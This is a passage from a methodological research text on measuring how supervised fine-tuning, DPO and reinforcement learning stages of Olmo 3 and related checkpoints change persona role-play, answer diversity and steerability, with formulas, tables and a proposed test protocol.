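A comprehension screen catches such cases before they reach the results. Huang and Cai required each checkpoint to distinguish clearly wrong actions from clearly acceptable ones with an AUC of at least 0.8 on a balanced panel of 102 stories. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher "wrong" score than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because only the ranking counts, a checkpoint that leans towards "wrong" on every story can still pass if it usually scores the wrong actions higher. This is sensible, since researchers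 may want to measure that general lean.

Checkpoints added later also had to pass a negation test. When the user's opinion changed from "wrong" to "not wrong", the model's reading had to shift accordingly in at least 80% of clear cases. A model that only repeats the last verdict word in the prompt would fail this test.

A persona study needs a similar screen in the same format as its main test. For example, a prompt might describe a captain who hates fish and ask whether he orders the cod or the beef. If a checkpoint can't answer such questions, its failure to play a captain means little. The screen should use only harmless personas that are not under study, because screening on cruelty, say, would exclude the very checkpoints that can no longer play cruel characters.

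Checkpoints that fail the screen should appear on a graph as gaps or hollow marks, never as zeros. Moskvoretskii and colleagues go further and use separate symbols for checkpoints that wrote incoherent text and those that wrote coherently without expressing the persona, and only the second group is evidence about personas.

### Log-odds, sampled answers and judges

With a forced choice, the tester doesn't need the model to write anything. One pass through the model gives the probability of each possible next token, and the log-odds of A against B are

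$$z = \log p(A) - \log p(B).$$

This readout has no sampling noise, and it detects changes too small to alter the model's choice. It also makes confident and unsure models easier to compare than probabilities do. A one-unit shift in log-odds can raise a probability from 50% to 73%, but from 95% to only 98%. If post-training makes a model more confident, a persona that shifts the log-odds by the same amount as before will seem to have lost influence when measured in probabilities.

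Log-odds have two problems. If training makes a model more decisive about everything, all its log-odds grow in size, including persona effects, so a larger effect needn't mean a more faithful persona. Log-odds also don't show how much probability lies outside the two options. A model that gives A 60% and B 30% has the same log-odds as one that gives them 2% and 1%, though the second would nearly always write something else. The tester should therefore also record the total probability of A and B.

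Sampled answers show what the model writes, and the log-odds don't always match them. Huang and Cai measured how much an opposing opinion shifted the model's response to factual claims, both in the log-odds and in sampled replies. Across claims, the correlation between the two effects was 0.92 for Olmo 3 7B Instruct. For Tülu 3 8B it rose from 0.58 after SFT to 0.75 after DPO and 0.81 in the finished model. The log-odds are therefore a poorer guide to behaviour after SFT than at later stages, and researchers who relied on them alone could mistake an improvement in the readout for a change in the model.

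A judge, usually another language model, has to score free text. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score each continuation from 0 to 100 in two separate calls, one for the trait and one for coherence. The trait judge could also return "REFUSAL" instead of a number. This separates refusals from poor performances, which the "no role-playing" label used by Lu and colleagues does not do.

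They repeated their comparison of descriptions, dialogues and stories with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge and found the same qualitative pattern. This is reassuring, but both judges are post-trained assistants and may both favor tidy prose. If so, they would underrate a convincing villain that a base model wrote in rambling prose. A person should therefore check a sample of scores from each stage separately, because good overall agreement with the judges could hide poor agreement on the base model.

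### Answer order

Many models favour an option because of its position, and averages can hide this. Huang and Cai asked every question with the two answers in both orders and compared the probability of "wrong". For Olmo 3 7B Instruct under role labels, with no pressure from the user, swapping the order shifted that probability by only 0.12 on average, but the standard deviation across stories was 0.56. The order strongly influenced the verdict on many stories, in different directions on different stories.

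Training can change this bias. In the Instruct lineage, the standard deviation rose from 0.31 to 0.50 at DPO, so a tester who used only one order would have seen verdicts change at that stage for reasons unrelated to morality. The same could easily happen with choices that a persona is supposed to influence.

Asking in both orders and averaging the log-odds removes a constant preference for one position. Zhou and colleagues also balanced their worked examples, whose correct answers run B, A, B, A, so that the examples don't bias the model toward one letter. But if position completely determines the answer, the two orders cancel when averaged and the persona seems to have no effect. It is therefore worth also reporting how often the preferred answer changes with the order.

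Comparing two conditions in the same order also helps, because much of the bias cancels when you subtract one from the other. For Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the effects of user pressure on individual stories had a reliability across the two orders of 0.71 on the log-odds scale, but −0.01 on the probability scale.

### Temperature, number of samples and length

Temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature $T$, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

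$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the model samples from its own distribution, and lower temperatures shift probability toward the likeliest tokens. Suppose the first word determines which character speaks, with a 99% chance of the adviser and a 1% chance of the pirate. At $T = 0.6$ the pirate's chance falls to about 1 in 2,100. Top-p sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens up to a set share of the probability, would remove the pirate at the common setting of 0.95.

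Karouzos and colleagues sampled every Olmo 3 checkpoint at $T = 0.6$ and top-p 0.95, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. They were right to match the settings, since otherwise the sampler would differ along with the weights. For rare personas, though, it is better to sample every checkpoint at $T = 1$ without top-p, because low temperatures can keep a persona from appearing in the samples even when the model can still produce it. The base model will produce more nonsense at that setting, which is another reason to score coherence separately.

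The number of samples limits what a tester can conclude from never seeing a persona. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt. With that many, a persona that appears in 10% of answers has about a 19% chance of never showing up, and one that appears in 1% has about an 85% chance. Seeing a 1% persona at least once with 95% confidence takes about 300 samples. Ten samples on each of many prompts are enough to test an explicit persona instruction, where the success rate should be high. Adding prompts usually helps more than drawing more samples from the same few, because one odd prompt then affects the result less.

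Comparisons need to account for answer length because checkpoints differ in how much they write. A longer answer gives a model more room to develop a character and more chances to break it. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) faced a related problem in *I've Seen How This Goes*, where they compared how varied the answers of four OLMo 2 7B stages were, using a measure that depends on length. For each prompt, they cut the answers from all stages to the same number of bytes, and they dropped the prompt if that number was below 50. This removed 111 of 300 prompts, including 61 of the 100 in one of their two sets. Persona researchers can avoid most of that loss by choosing questions that call for at least a paragraph.

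Khoriaty and colleagues also ran the base model on raw prompts and the later stages through their chat template, so both the weights and the prompt format change between base and SFT in their data. The format stays the same across the later stages.

Testers can cut answers to a common length to measure how well a model takes on a persona, but they need the full text to measure whether it can sustain one. Base models also tend to keep writing after they have answered, as with the passage about the speed of light after 2+2, so the tester should cut each output where a new question or speaker begins.

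### Reasoning text

Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the base and Instruct models normally don't. When the model is playing a pirate, its reasoning may discuss the pirate in an analyst's voice, and a judge who reads it may lower the score for breaking character. Karouzos and colleagues therefore removed the reasoning and scored only the answer a user would read.

The alternative is to start the model's reply with an empty thinking block, so that it answers without reasoning first. This makes the form of the output more like Instruct's, but Think's training did not prepare it to answer this way. When Karouzos and colleagues tried it, accuracy fell by 18% on grade-school arithmetic and 32% on competition geometry. Quality hardly changed on open-ended instructions and fell by 4% on story prompts, which is more encouraging for persona work. Huang and Cai also used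 an empty block when they sampled replies from Think. On factual claims, those replies correlated with the log-odds at only 0.52, compared with 0.92 for Instruct.

The main method should be removing the reasoning afterwards, with suppressing it as a check. If a persona is missing from the normal answers but appears when the model can't reason first, the reasoning is probably steering the model away from it. The token limit must leave room for the reasoning to finish. A cap of 100 new tokens, which Khoriaty and colleagues used for OLMo 2, would cut Think off before many of its answers began.

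### A protocol for Olmo 3 7B

The following design tests eight checkpoints with ten personas, each paired with an opposite, such as a cruel landlord and a kind one. These numbers are a reasonable starting point for a small research group.

1. **Collect the checkpoints.** Download the base (Olmo-3-1025-7B), the SFT, DPO and finished versions of both Instruct and Think, and the last checkpoint of ordinary pretraining as a second baseline. Run them all at the same numerical precision. When Zhou and colleagues moved Qwen2.5 from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic, the only significant gain in one set of 42 comparisons disappeared.

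2. **Write the prompts.** Prepare 40 two-option situations for the completion template and 20 open situations for free text. Word each persona in two ways. Put the free-text prompts into third-person descriptions for all eight checkpoints, and into the chat template for the six post-trained ones.

3. **Screen every checkpoint in every format.** Use about 100 questions with clear answers and harmless personas, and require an AUC of 0.8. For free text, have a judge check coherence on harmless personas instead. Mark failures as missing data.

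4. **Measure the forced choices.** Ask each question in both answer orders. With ten pairs of personas, 40 situations, two wordings and two orders, this takes 3,200 passes per checkpoint. Subtract the log-odds under the opposite persona from those under the persona, average over the orders, and record how much probability falls outside A and B.

5. **Sample free text.** Draw ten answers per situation and persona at $T = 1$ with no top-p limit, using one wording to begin with. For the ten main personas, that makes 16,000 descriptions and 12,000 chat answers. Remove Think's reasoning, then repeat a fifth of its prompts with an empty thinking block. To study default behaviour, add at least 300 answers per checkpoint with no persona.

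6. **Judge the answers without revealing the checkpoint.** Use one fixed version of one judge model to score trait and coherence separately and to label refusals. Score the answers at a common length and again in full. Check 50 answers per checkpoint by hand.

7. **Compare neighbouring stages within each format.** Compare Instruct SFT with Think SFT, from which it started, as well as with the base. Treat a drop as a change in the model only if it survives both wordings and both answer orders, and appears in the chat template as well wherever that comparison is possible. If a persona disappears in one format but not in another, report a loss of steerability in that format and keep the persona in the model's range.

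## Measuring how varied a model's answers are at each stage

The simplest test of default behaviour is to send a model the same prompt many times, without a persona, and measure how much the answers differ. If post-training has concentrated the default on one character, the answers should become more alike. Several groups have run this test on checkpoints from different stages of training. But they measure the variety of the texts, which can change even when the variety of characters doesn't.

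### The main measures

Suppose a model gives four answers to "Should I lend my brother money?" Three recommend, in slightly different words, lending it if the user can afford to. The fourth says never to lend money to family.

An embedding model turns each answer $i$ into a vector $e_i$, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. For $K$ answers, the mean pairwise embedding distance is

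$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

In an idealised case, the three "yes" answers have identical vectors and the "no" answer has a vector at right angles to them. Three of the six pairs then have a cosine of 1 and the other three have a cosine of 0, so $D = 0.5$.

The Vendi score turns the same cosines into an effective number of different answers. It arranges them in a $K \times K$ matrix, divides the matrix by $K$, and computes

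$$\text{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big),$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues. Here they are 3/4 and 1/4, which gives 1.75. The score is below 2 because the split is uneven. As Karouzos and colleagues point out, the two measures share their input, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

A third measure is based on whether answers contradict each other. For each pair of answers, a classifier estimates the probability that one entails the other and the probability that it contradicts it. The pair's score $s_{ij}$ is the entailment probability minus the contradiction probability, averaged over both directions. The overall measure is one minus the average $s_{ij}$.

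| Four answers | Embedding distance | Vendi score | Contradiction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All say yes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three yes, one no | 0.50 | 1.75 | 1.00 |
| Two yes, two no | 0.67 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Four unrelated replies | 1 | 4 | 1.00 |

A contradiction score of 1 can mean either that the answers are unrelated or that their agreements and disagreements cancel out. The classifier was built for single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues matched the sentences of long answers by position, first with first, second with second, and so on, which is a crude way to compare two stories.

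The branching factor works with the model's probabilities instead of finished texts. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, define it as

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N} H(Y_{1:N} \mid x)\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$. It is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at an average step. If a model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, $B = 2$.

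The branching factor averages over an answer's length, so a choice between characters may barely raise it. Suppose a model's first token picks one of four equally likely characters, each of whom then recites a fixed speech. Over 100 tokens, $B = 4^{1/100}$, or about 1.01. By comparison, a model that always plays the same character but chooses between two equally likely synonyms at every token has $B = 2$.

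*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) gives a related example in which the branching factor and differences between samples rank two models in opposite orders. One model chooses evenly between two near-synonyms that lead to nearly identical text. The other follows one path 99% of the time and a very different one 1% of the time. The first has the higher branching factor, but Yang counts the second as more diverse across samples. If diversity is measured by mean pairwise distance, however, the second model scores higher only if the synonyms lead to extremely similar texts, because two of its samples take different paths less than 2% of the time.

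### Variety across the Olmo 3 lineages

In the most detailed of these studies, Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B: the base, three from Think, three from Instruct and six RL-Zero models. Their 15 tasks, most with about 500 prompts, include summarisation, coding, mathematics, story-writing and conversations on contested topics. They reported the following changes in embedding distance, as percentages of the base model's distance.

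| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 in Think and 0.11 in Instruct. The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8, so 16 answers from a finished model are less varied than two completely different answers. Sampling settings can't explain a drop of that size, because the base model's distance is 0.37 at its own recommended settings.

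A count of distinct word sequences would have given the opposite result for stories, because the finished Think model used more varied wording than the base model to write more similar stories. That measure rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base's variety on average, partly because training changed them so little outside their own tasks. A judge model preferred their stories to the base's only about half the time, compared with 97% for finished Think and Instruct. Some RL-Zero models still lost a lot of variety on Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, where those trained for code, instruction-following and general tasks kept only 49% to 56%. Reinforcement learning can therefore narrow answers to ordinary requests even without example answers or preference pairs, though the longer code run kept 98%.

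### The recovery at Instruct SFT

The published table makes it look as if Instruct SFT removed 38% of the base's variety. But that stage started from the Think SFT checkpoint, which had only 38% left. The actual path is

$$100 \xrightarrow{\text{Think SFT}} 38 \xrightarrow{\text{Instruct SFT}} 62 \xrightarrow{\text{DPO}} 39 \xrightarrow{\text{RL}} 34.$$

The changes are −62, +24, −23 and −5 points. Training on the Instruct examples restored 24 of the 62 lost points. The table combines that gain with the earlier loss into a single −38, but Karouzos and colleagues describe the recovery in their text, where they put the median at 40% of the lost variety.

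The corrected path also makes DPO look more important, because it is the only stage specific to Instruct that causes a large loss. Instruct's DPO removed 37% of the remaining variety, whereas Think's removed about 11%. Think had less variety left to lose, but this only partly explains its smaller loss. At Instruct's rate, it would have lost 14 points instead of 4. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that once a model's answers are nearly all alike, the preferred and rejected answers are both typical of it, so DPO has little contrast to learn from. That is plausible, but the two lineages also used different preference pairs.

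The recovery was uneven. The next table divides the published distances for individual tasks by the base model's.

| Task | Base | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 tasks | 100 | 38 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 100 | 34 | 93 | 45 | 33 |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 100 | 44 | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | 100 | 25 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
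| WildBench (hard user requests) | 100 | 48 | 39 | 36 | 35 |

Instruct SFT restored nearly all the lost variety on TruthfulQA, but only 7 points on stories and 10 on contested topics, the two areas where a change of character would matter most. Variety fell further on WildBench. The 24-point average therefore overstates how much the broader data helped with the kinds of answers persona researchers care about.

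### Wrong answers and narrower right ones

A base model's answers can differ because many of them are wrong. Training that removes these errors reduces variety without narrowing the model's range of characters. Karouzos and colleagues separated the two effects on six tasks with checkable answers. They computed the embedding distance over all 16 answers, then over only the correct ones for prompts with at least two correct answers. Any drop in the second distance is narrowing among correct answers.

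On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the distance over all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in Think, a drop of 0.121. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop of 0.085. By that calculation, about 70% of the overall drop came from narrowing among correct answers and 30% from removing errors.

The paper reports a narrowing share of 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval (instructions with checkable constraints), 38% for MBPP (short programs) and less than 10% for HumanEval (also programming). The MBPP figure looks doubtful because subtracting the published distances gives 65% for Think and 62% for Instruct. The 38% may instead be the share due to removing errors. With either MBPP figure, IFEval has the highest narrowing share and HumanEval the lowest.

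Comparing only correct answers introduces a selection bias. A weak checkpoint gets two correct answers mainly on easy prompts, so the base model's variety is measured on easier prompts than the finished model's. Answers to easy problems tend to be more alike, which could make the base model look less varied than it is and hide some of the narrowing. Using only prompts that every checkpoint answered correctly at least twice would fix this, but it would exclude many prompts.

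Narrowing among right answers also makes it less useful to sample several answers. Taking the most common of 16 answers instead of a single answer raises accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points for the base model and 0.4 points for Think. Think already gets 93% right, so it has little room to improve, but 16 near-copies also give almost no more information than one.

Stories and contested questions have no correct answer to filter by. A persona study could filter by coherence instead, measuring variety only among answers that a judge rates as readable and on topic. This would keep the base model's digressions from counting as variety.

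### Testing whether the reasoning causes the loss

Think's answers might be alike because the model's reasoning reaches the same conclusion each time. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues reran the three Think checkpoints with an empty thinking block. If the reasoning was making the answers alike, they should have become more varied without it.

Switching off the reasoning barely changed the variety of answers on most tasks. For the finished model, embedding distance rose from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM and from 0.199 to 0.245 on stories, far below the base model's 0.408 and 0.540. The paper concludes that the loss of variety is in the weights and that switching off the reasoning never restores it.

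The paper's own figures for summaries contradict the word "never". On TL;DR (Reddit posts), the distance doubled from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On CNN/DailyMail (news articles), it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, against 0.279 for the base model. The summaries also got worse. The share that the judge preferred to the reference summary fell from 38.2% to 12.5% on TL;DR and from 97.8% to 49.6% on CNN/DailyMail. Much of the extra variety may therefore come from summaries being bad in different ways. The paper's conclusion holds up for stories and contested topics.

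### Value-laden questions

On questions where people's perspectives differ, the finished Think model lost 78% of the base model's embedding distance on PRISM and 79% on TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues call these the steepest losses. They attribute them to the two models that generated the SFT data's reasoning traces, saying those models could not represent the range of views that such questions require.

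The pattern is less clear than that. Think lost 80% of its variety on XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news articles, but only 48% on WildBench, which the paper also counts as a test of value pluralism. The loss of variety wasn't an improvement even on TruthfulQA, which is mostly about facts that people commonly get wrong. Accuracy fell from 10.0% to 8.6%, and the share of questions with at least one correct answer among 16 fell from 28.5% to 19.3%. Think's answers seem to have converged on particular wrong ones.

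On PRISM, the finished Think and Instruct models have almost the same embedding distance (0.091 and 0.090), but Think's contradiction score is 1.04 and Instruct's is 0.95, compared with 1.09 for the base model. Think's answers may still take opposing positions in similar language, or they may just be inconsistent, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge. The classifier matches sentences by position, comparing the third sentence of one long reply with the third sentence of another, so a gap of 0.09 is a reason to read the answers but supports few conclusions by itself.

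### OLMo 2 and a separate comparison of DPO and PPO

Khoriaty and colleagues measured OLMo 2 7B with a different tool, progressive conditional surprise. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the answers to a prompt one after another. If they share a pattern, each new answer becomes easier to predict. The surprise at the $k$-th answer $r_k$ is

$$a_k = -\frac{1}{\lVert r_k \rVert} \log_2 \theta(r_k \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{k-1}, p),$$

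where $\theta$ is the reading model's probability, $p$ is the prompt and $\lVert r_k \rVert$ is the answer's length in bytes. They drew ten answers per prompt and averaged the surprise at the last one over 25 random orderings.

Random text would score very high on this measure, because seeing some of it doesn't help the model predict the rest. Khoriaty and colleagues therefore multiply the result by a coherence term, $C = 2^{-\bar h}$, where $\bar h$ is the model's average surprise, in bits per byte, when it is given each answer alone. If the average surprise is 1 bit per byte for answers given alone, and the last answer still has 0.8 bits per byte after the other nine, the score is $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

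In principle, this measure can detect a shared voice that embeddings would miss, since a language model can learn a manner of speaking from examples. But it doesn't separate voice from content. It was also slightly worse than embeddings at matching labels from human-written sets of similar and varied texts. On the set where it did best, its accuracy was 84.6%, compared with 89.7% for embeddings.

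On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, the score fell from 0.481 in the base model to 0.329 after SFT, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after RLVR. SFT accounts for about three quarters of the total drop on AlpacaEval and a little under two thirds of the drop on NoveltyBench, whose prompts invite varied answers. The printed p-value for the test of whether DPO lowered the AlpacaEval score is 1.0, which conflicts with the text's description of the drop as significant. The 1.0 is probably an error, because an average fall of 0.044 over 150 prompts, with a standardised effect of 0.675, should be easy to detect.

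Yang measured the branching factor of OLMo 2 at two sizes, using prompts built from human-written story plots. Yang also measured it for checkpoints from the RLHFlow and OpenRLHF projects, where several models were trained from the same SFT model. This allows a comparison of DPO with PPO, the reinforcement learning method Ai2 used for Tülu 3. In these checkpoints, the branching factor was 4.05 for the base model, 2.35 after SFT, 2.17 after DPO and 2.19 after PPO.

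The next table gives the losses as percentages of the base model's score, except for Yang's OLMo 2 figures, which are as published.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Embedding distance | 62 | 4 | gain of 4 |
| OLMo 2 7B, AlpacaEval | Conditional surprise | 32 | 9 | 1 |
| OLMo 2 7B, NoveltyBench | Conditional surprise | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| OLMo 2 7B, stories | Branching factor | 42.3 | 20.5 | – |
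| OLMo 2 13B, stories | Branching factor | 14.9 | 25.6 | – |
| RLHFlow checkpoints, stories | Branching factor | 42 | 4 | 4 (PPO, straight after SFT) |

SFT causes most of the loss in every row except OLMo 2 13B, where DPO removed more. For OLMo 2 7B, two quite different measures both show SFT causing the larger share. Yang infers that the split between SFT and DPO depends on the training recipe and model size. That may be right, but the evidence is one training run per size and only 11 story plots.

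RLVR had little effect in OLMo 2 7B and slightly increased variety in Olmo 3 Think. In Olmo 3 Instruct it reduced variety by 5 points on average but by 37 on GSM8K, where training reinforces whichever solution most reliably passes the check. The effect of reinforcement learning evidently depends on how similar the test is to the rewarded task.

Some of the apparent drop in variety from SFT in OLMo 2 and the RLHFlow models may come from switching to a chat template after the base model. This switch affects both Yang's results and those of Khoriaty and colleagues. Also running the SFT checkpoint on raw prompts would show how much of its drop comes from the template.

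Yang also tested iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest answers. It preserved some of the breadth that ordinary DPO removed. Yang suggests that the latest answers expose the model to less common possibilities. But PPO also trains on the model's latest answers, and it narrowed the model about as much as ordinary DPO did, so using those answers can't be the whole explanation.

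### From varied text to varied characters

None of these studies examined which character was giving the answers. One character can give many different answers. A cautious adviser, for example, might recommend lending the money, drawing up a contract or talking to the brother first. Different characters can also give the same answer. If a pirate and an adviser both name George W. Bush, an embedding model that mainly represents meaning may place their answers close together.

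Errors also make a model's answers more varied. Ten wrong answers to an arithmetic problem may differ widely without reflecting ten personalities. On HumanEval, over 90% of the lost variety came from incorrect programs.

Mean pairwise distance makes the problem easy to see. Let $q$ be the chance that two randomly chosen answers come from different characters. Then

$$D = (1-q)\,D_{\text{same}} + q\,D_{\text{different}},$$

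where the two terms are the average distances between answers from the same character and from different ones. With invented numbers, two finished models might compare with their base like this.

| Model | $q$ | $D_{\text{same}}$ | $D_{\text{different}}$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Finished model X | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Finished model Y | 0 | 0.15 | – | 0.15 |

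Both finished models have lost 62% of the base's variety, as Think did at SFT. Model X still speaks as all the same characters equally often, but each character has become more repetitive. Model Y speaks as only one character. We can't tell from the published distances which of these models Olmo 3 resembles. Karouzos and colleagues similarly note that their measures can detect that a distribution of viewpoints has narrowed, but not which perspectives it has lost.

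*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) describes a case in which a model's answers and the structure behind them changed at different times. Six Olmo 3 7B checkpoints rated everyday situations, each tied to one of 15 emotions, on scales such as how pleasant or effortful they were. Even after pretraining alone, the models rated situations involving the same emotion more uniformly than people did. The separation between emotions grew most during mid-training. Post-training didn't change either pattern very much, but it concentrated the models' probability on fewer of the possible ratings. Measuring only the spread of possible answers to each question would have shown narrowing in post-training, but not that the underlying pattern was already there.

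A model that loses characters from its default answers may still be able to play them when told to. Yang and colleagues have some evidence that post-training selects a narrow way of answering that the base model already has. They let the base version of Llama 3 70B write most of each answer, but a smaller post-trained Llama supplied the next word whenever the base model was unsure of it. Most of the supplied words came early in the answer, and the base model's branching factor then fell quickly. A few words in an assistant's style were enough to make the rest of the base model's answer predictable. This supports the idea that post-training narrows the default by selection, but it doesn't test whether the finished model can still answer differently when told to play someone else.

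Measuring default characters directly requires labeling the speakers. The 300 or more answers without a persona in the Olmo 3 protocol would be enough for a first attempt. The protocol's judge could sort them by apparent character, and the researcher could then report $q$ and $D_{\text{same}}$ separately for each stage.

Labelling can also identify rare characters that have little effect on average distances. If a pirate gives one answer in 100 and an adviser gives the rest, the chance that two answers come from different characters is only about 2%, so losing the pirate would lower $D$ by at most 0.02, even if the pirate's answers were at right angles to the adviser's.

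## Measuring how strongly each checkpoint responds to a persona prompt

A model that answers as a polite adviser by default may still play a gambler convincingly when prompted to. Researchers measure this steerability by naming a persona in the prompt and seeing how much the answer changes.

The cleanest version of the test changes one attribute of the persona, keeps the rest of the prompt the same, and records the shift in log-odds between two possible answers. Zhou and colleagues define this persona effect as

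$$d = z(q, v_1) - z(q, v_2),$$

where $z$ is the log-odds of answer A against answer B, $q$ is the question, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ are two values of the attribute, such as high and low tolerance for risk. If the model favours A for reasons unrelated to the persona, that preference appears in both terms and cancels.

Suppose the question is whether to leave a salaried job to open a restaurant, and A means yes. The numbers below are invented.

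| Checkpoint | Log-odds of yes, risk-taker | Log-odds of yes, cautious person | Persona effect | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.8 (69%) | −0.2 (45%) | 1.0 | – |
| SFT | 1.1 (75%) | −0.4 (40%) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| DPO | 2.0 (88%) | −0.7 (33%) | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The gain is the factor by which a training step multiplies the persona effect. A gain above 1 means the step strengthened the effect, a gain between 0 and 1 means the step weakened it, and a negative gain means the persona now shifts the answer in the opposite direction.

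A single question gives a noisy estimate, so Zhou and colleagues fit gains across many questions by least squares. Suppose that on a second question the effect is 2.0 both before and after SFT. The best single gain for the two questions is

$$g = \frac{1.0 \times 1.5 + 2.0 \times 2.0}{1.0^2 + 2.0^2} = 1.1,$$

which predicts effects of 1.1 and 2.2. The squared error of that prediction is 0.20, compared with 0.25 for predicting that SFT changes nothing. The ratio of the two errors is 0.8, so the multiplier removes only a fifth of the error. If SFT had strengthened both effects by half, the ratio would be zero.

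### Fifty-seven attributes in seven pairs of models

Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes, including age, country, sleep quality, religious belief and taste in hobbies. They wrote 287 one-line statements for these attributes, such as "You accept moderate risk." They fitted gains on 181 questions about opinions, decisions and the acceptability of other people's behaviour, then tested the gains on 45 new questions. They used seven pairs of base and post-trained checkpoints with 7 to 9 billion parameters: OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

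With 57 attributes and three kinds of question, each pair has 171 gains. In Olmo 3, SFT amplified the persona effect in 157 of these cases. The effect of gender, however, shrank for all three kinds of question, possibly because the SFT data contain many answers that treat men and women alike. Ai2 has published the data, so anyone could check this. Post-training does not always make a model more responsive. Across the seven pairs, the average size of persona effects after training ranged from 0.76 to 4.96 times the base level.

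Separate gains for each attribute and kind of question predicted Olmo 3's answers to new questions slightly better than one shared gain did. The typical error fell from 1.054 to 1.010 in log-odds, while the effects themselves had a typical size of 1.72. After correction for multiple comparisons, only Olmo 3 and Qwen2.5 showed a significant improvement, and only Olmo 3's held up in every check, including chat templates, reversed answer order and a fresh set of questions. So SFT changed some attributes more than others in Olmo 3, but even 171 gains leave much of its effect on individual answers unexplained.

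### SFT reshapes persona effects and DPO mostly enlarges them

Zhou and colleagues also ran the test stage by stage on the three lineages with public SFT and DPO checkpoints. The error ratios in the next table are theirs, and the other two columns are approximate values derived from their published totals.

| Lineage | Step | Growth in overall size of effects | Best single gain | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
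| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Base → SFT | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.966 |
| | SFT → DPO | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.274 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Base → SFT | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.636 |
| | SFT → DPO | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.219 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Base → SFT | – | – | 0.633 |
| | SFT → DPO | – | – | 0.308 |

In Olmo 3, the ratio of 0.966 at SFT means that scaling all persona effects by the best single gain removes only about 3% of the error. Persona effects grew by about half overall during SFT, but too unevenly for a single gain to describe the change well. At DPO, a single gain removes about 73% of the error. DPO mostly strengthened the responses that remained after SFT, in roughly the same proportions, though the remaining 27% of the error reflects other changes.

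Olmo 3's final RLVR step also has an error ratio of 0.966, but for a different reason. The step changed persona effects so little that there was almost no error for a multiplier to remove. The ratio therefore means little unless the size of the change is reported with it.

DPO may look so uniform in Tülu 3 because it changed the persona effects much less than SFT did, and a small change is easier to approximate with one multiplier. This can't explain the result in Olmo 3, where SFT and DPO changed the effects by similar amounts, 0.89 and 0.87 times the effects' size at the start of each stage.

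The Olmo 3 figure for SFT covers two rounds of SFT on very different data, because Zhou and colleagues used the Instruct SFT checkpoint, which Ai2 trained from Think SFT. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 had only one round each, and their ratios are much lower. Perhaps the second round made Olmo 3's changes so uneven. Running the same prompts on the Think SFT checkpoint would be an easy way to check.

Gains measured in one model also predict another model's responses poorly. Zhou and colleagues rescaled each model's pattern of gains to fit each of the other six models, then compared its predictions with those of a single shared gain. The borrowed pattern did worse in 40 of 42 cases, and significantly worse in 29. Even between Tülu 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct, which share a base model, borrowing the pattern did not significantly improve predictions. A finding such as Olmo 3's shrinking gender effect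 therefore has to be tested again in every lineage.

The effects also depend heavily on what else the prompt contains. When Zhou and colleagues put an attribute into a full profile of an invented person, its effect on the base models fell to between 2% and 10% of what it had been alone. A model that responds strongly to "You accept moderate risk" may respond very little when the same trait is one detail in a full profile.

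### A stronger response can be a worse imitation

Suppose 60% of young people and 50% of older people agree with a statement. A base model predicts 58% and 52%, and its post-trained version predicts 90% and 20%. The post-trained model responds far more strongly to age, but its predictions are less accurate for both groups.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in US survey data. They compared two ways of choosing a checkpoint from each of eight model families: take the one that responds most to personas, or take the one that best matches human answers on a separate set of questions. The more responsive checkpoint was always a post-trained one. In six of the eight families, choosing it gave a worse match to people. On questions comparing age groups and sexes, the cost was 0.23 nats for Olmo 3 and 1.26 for Qwen2.5. (A nat is a unit of prediction error. For a yes-or-no question, always guessing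 50% costs 0.69.)

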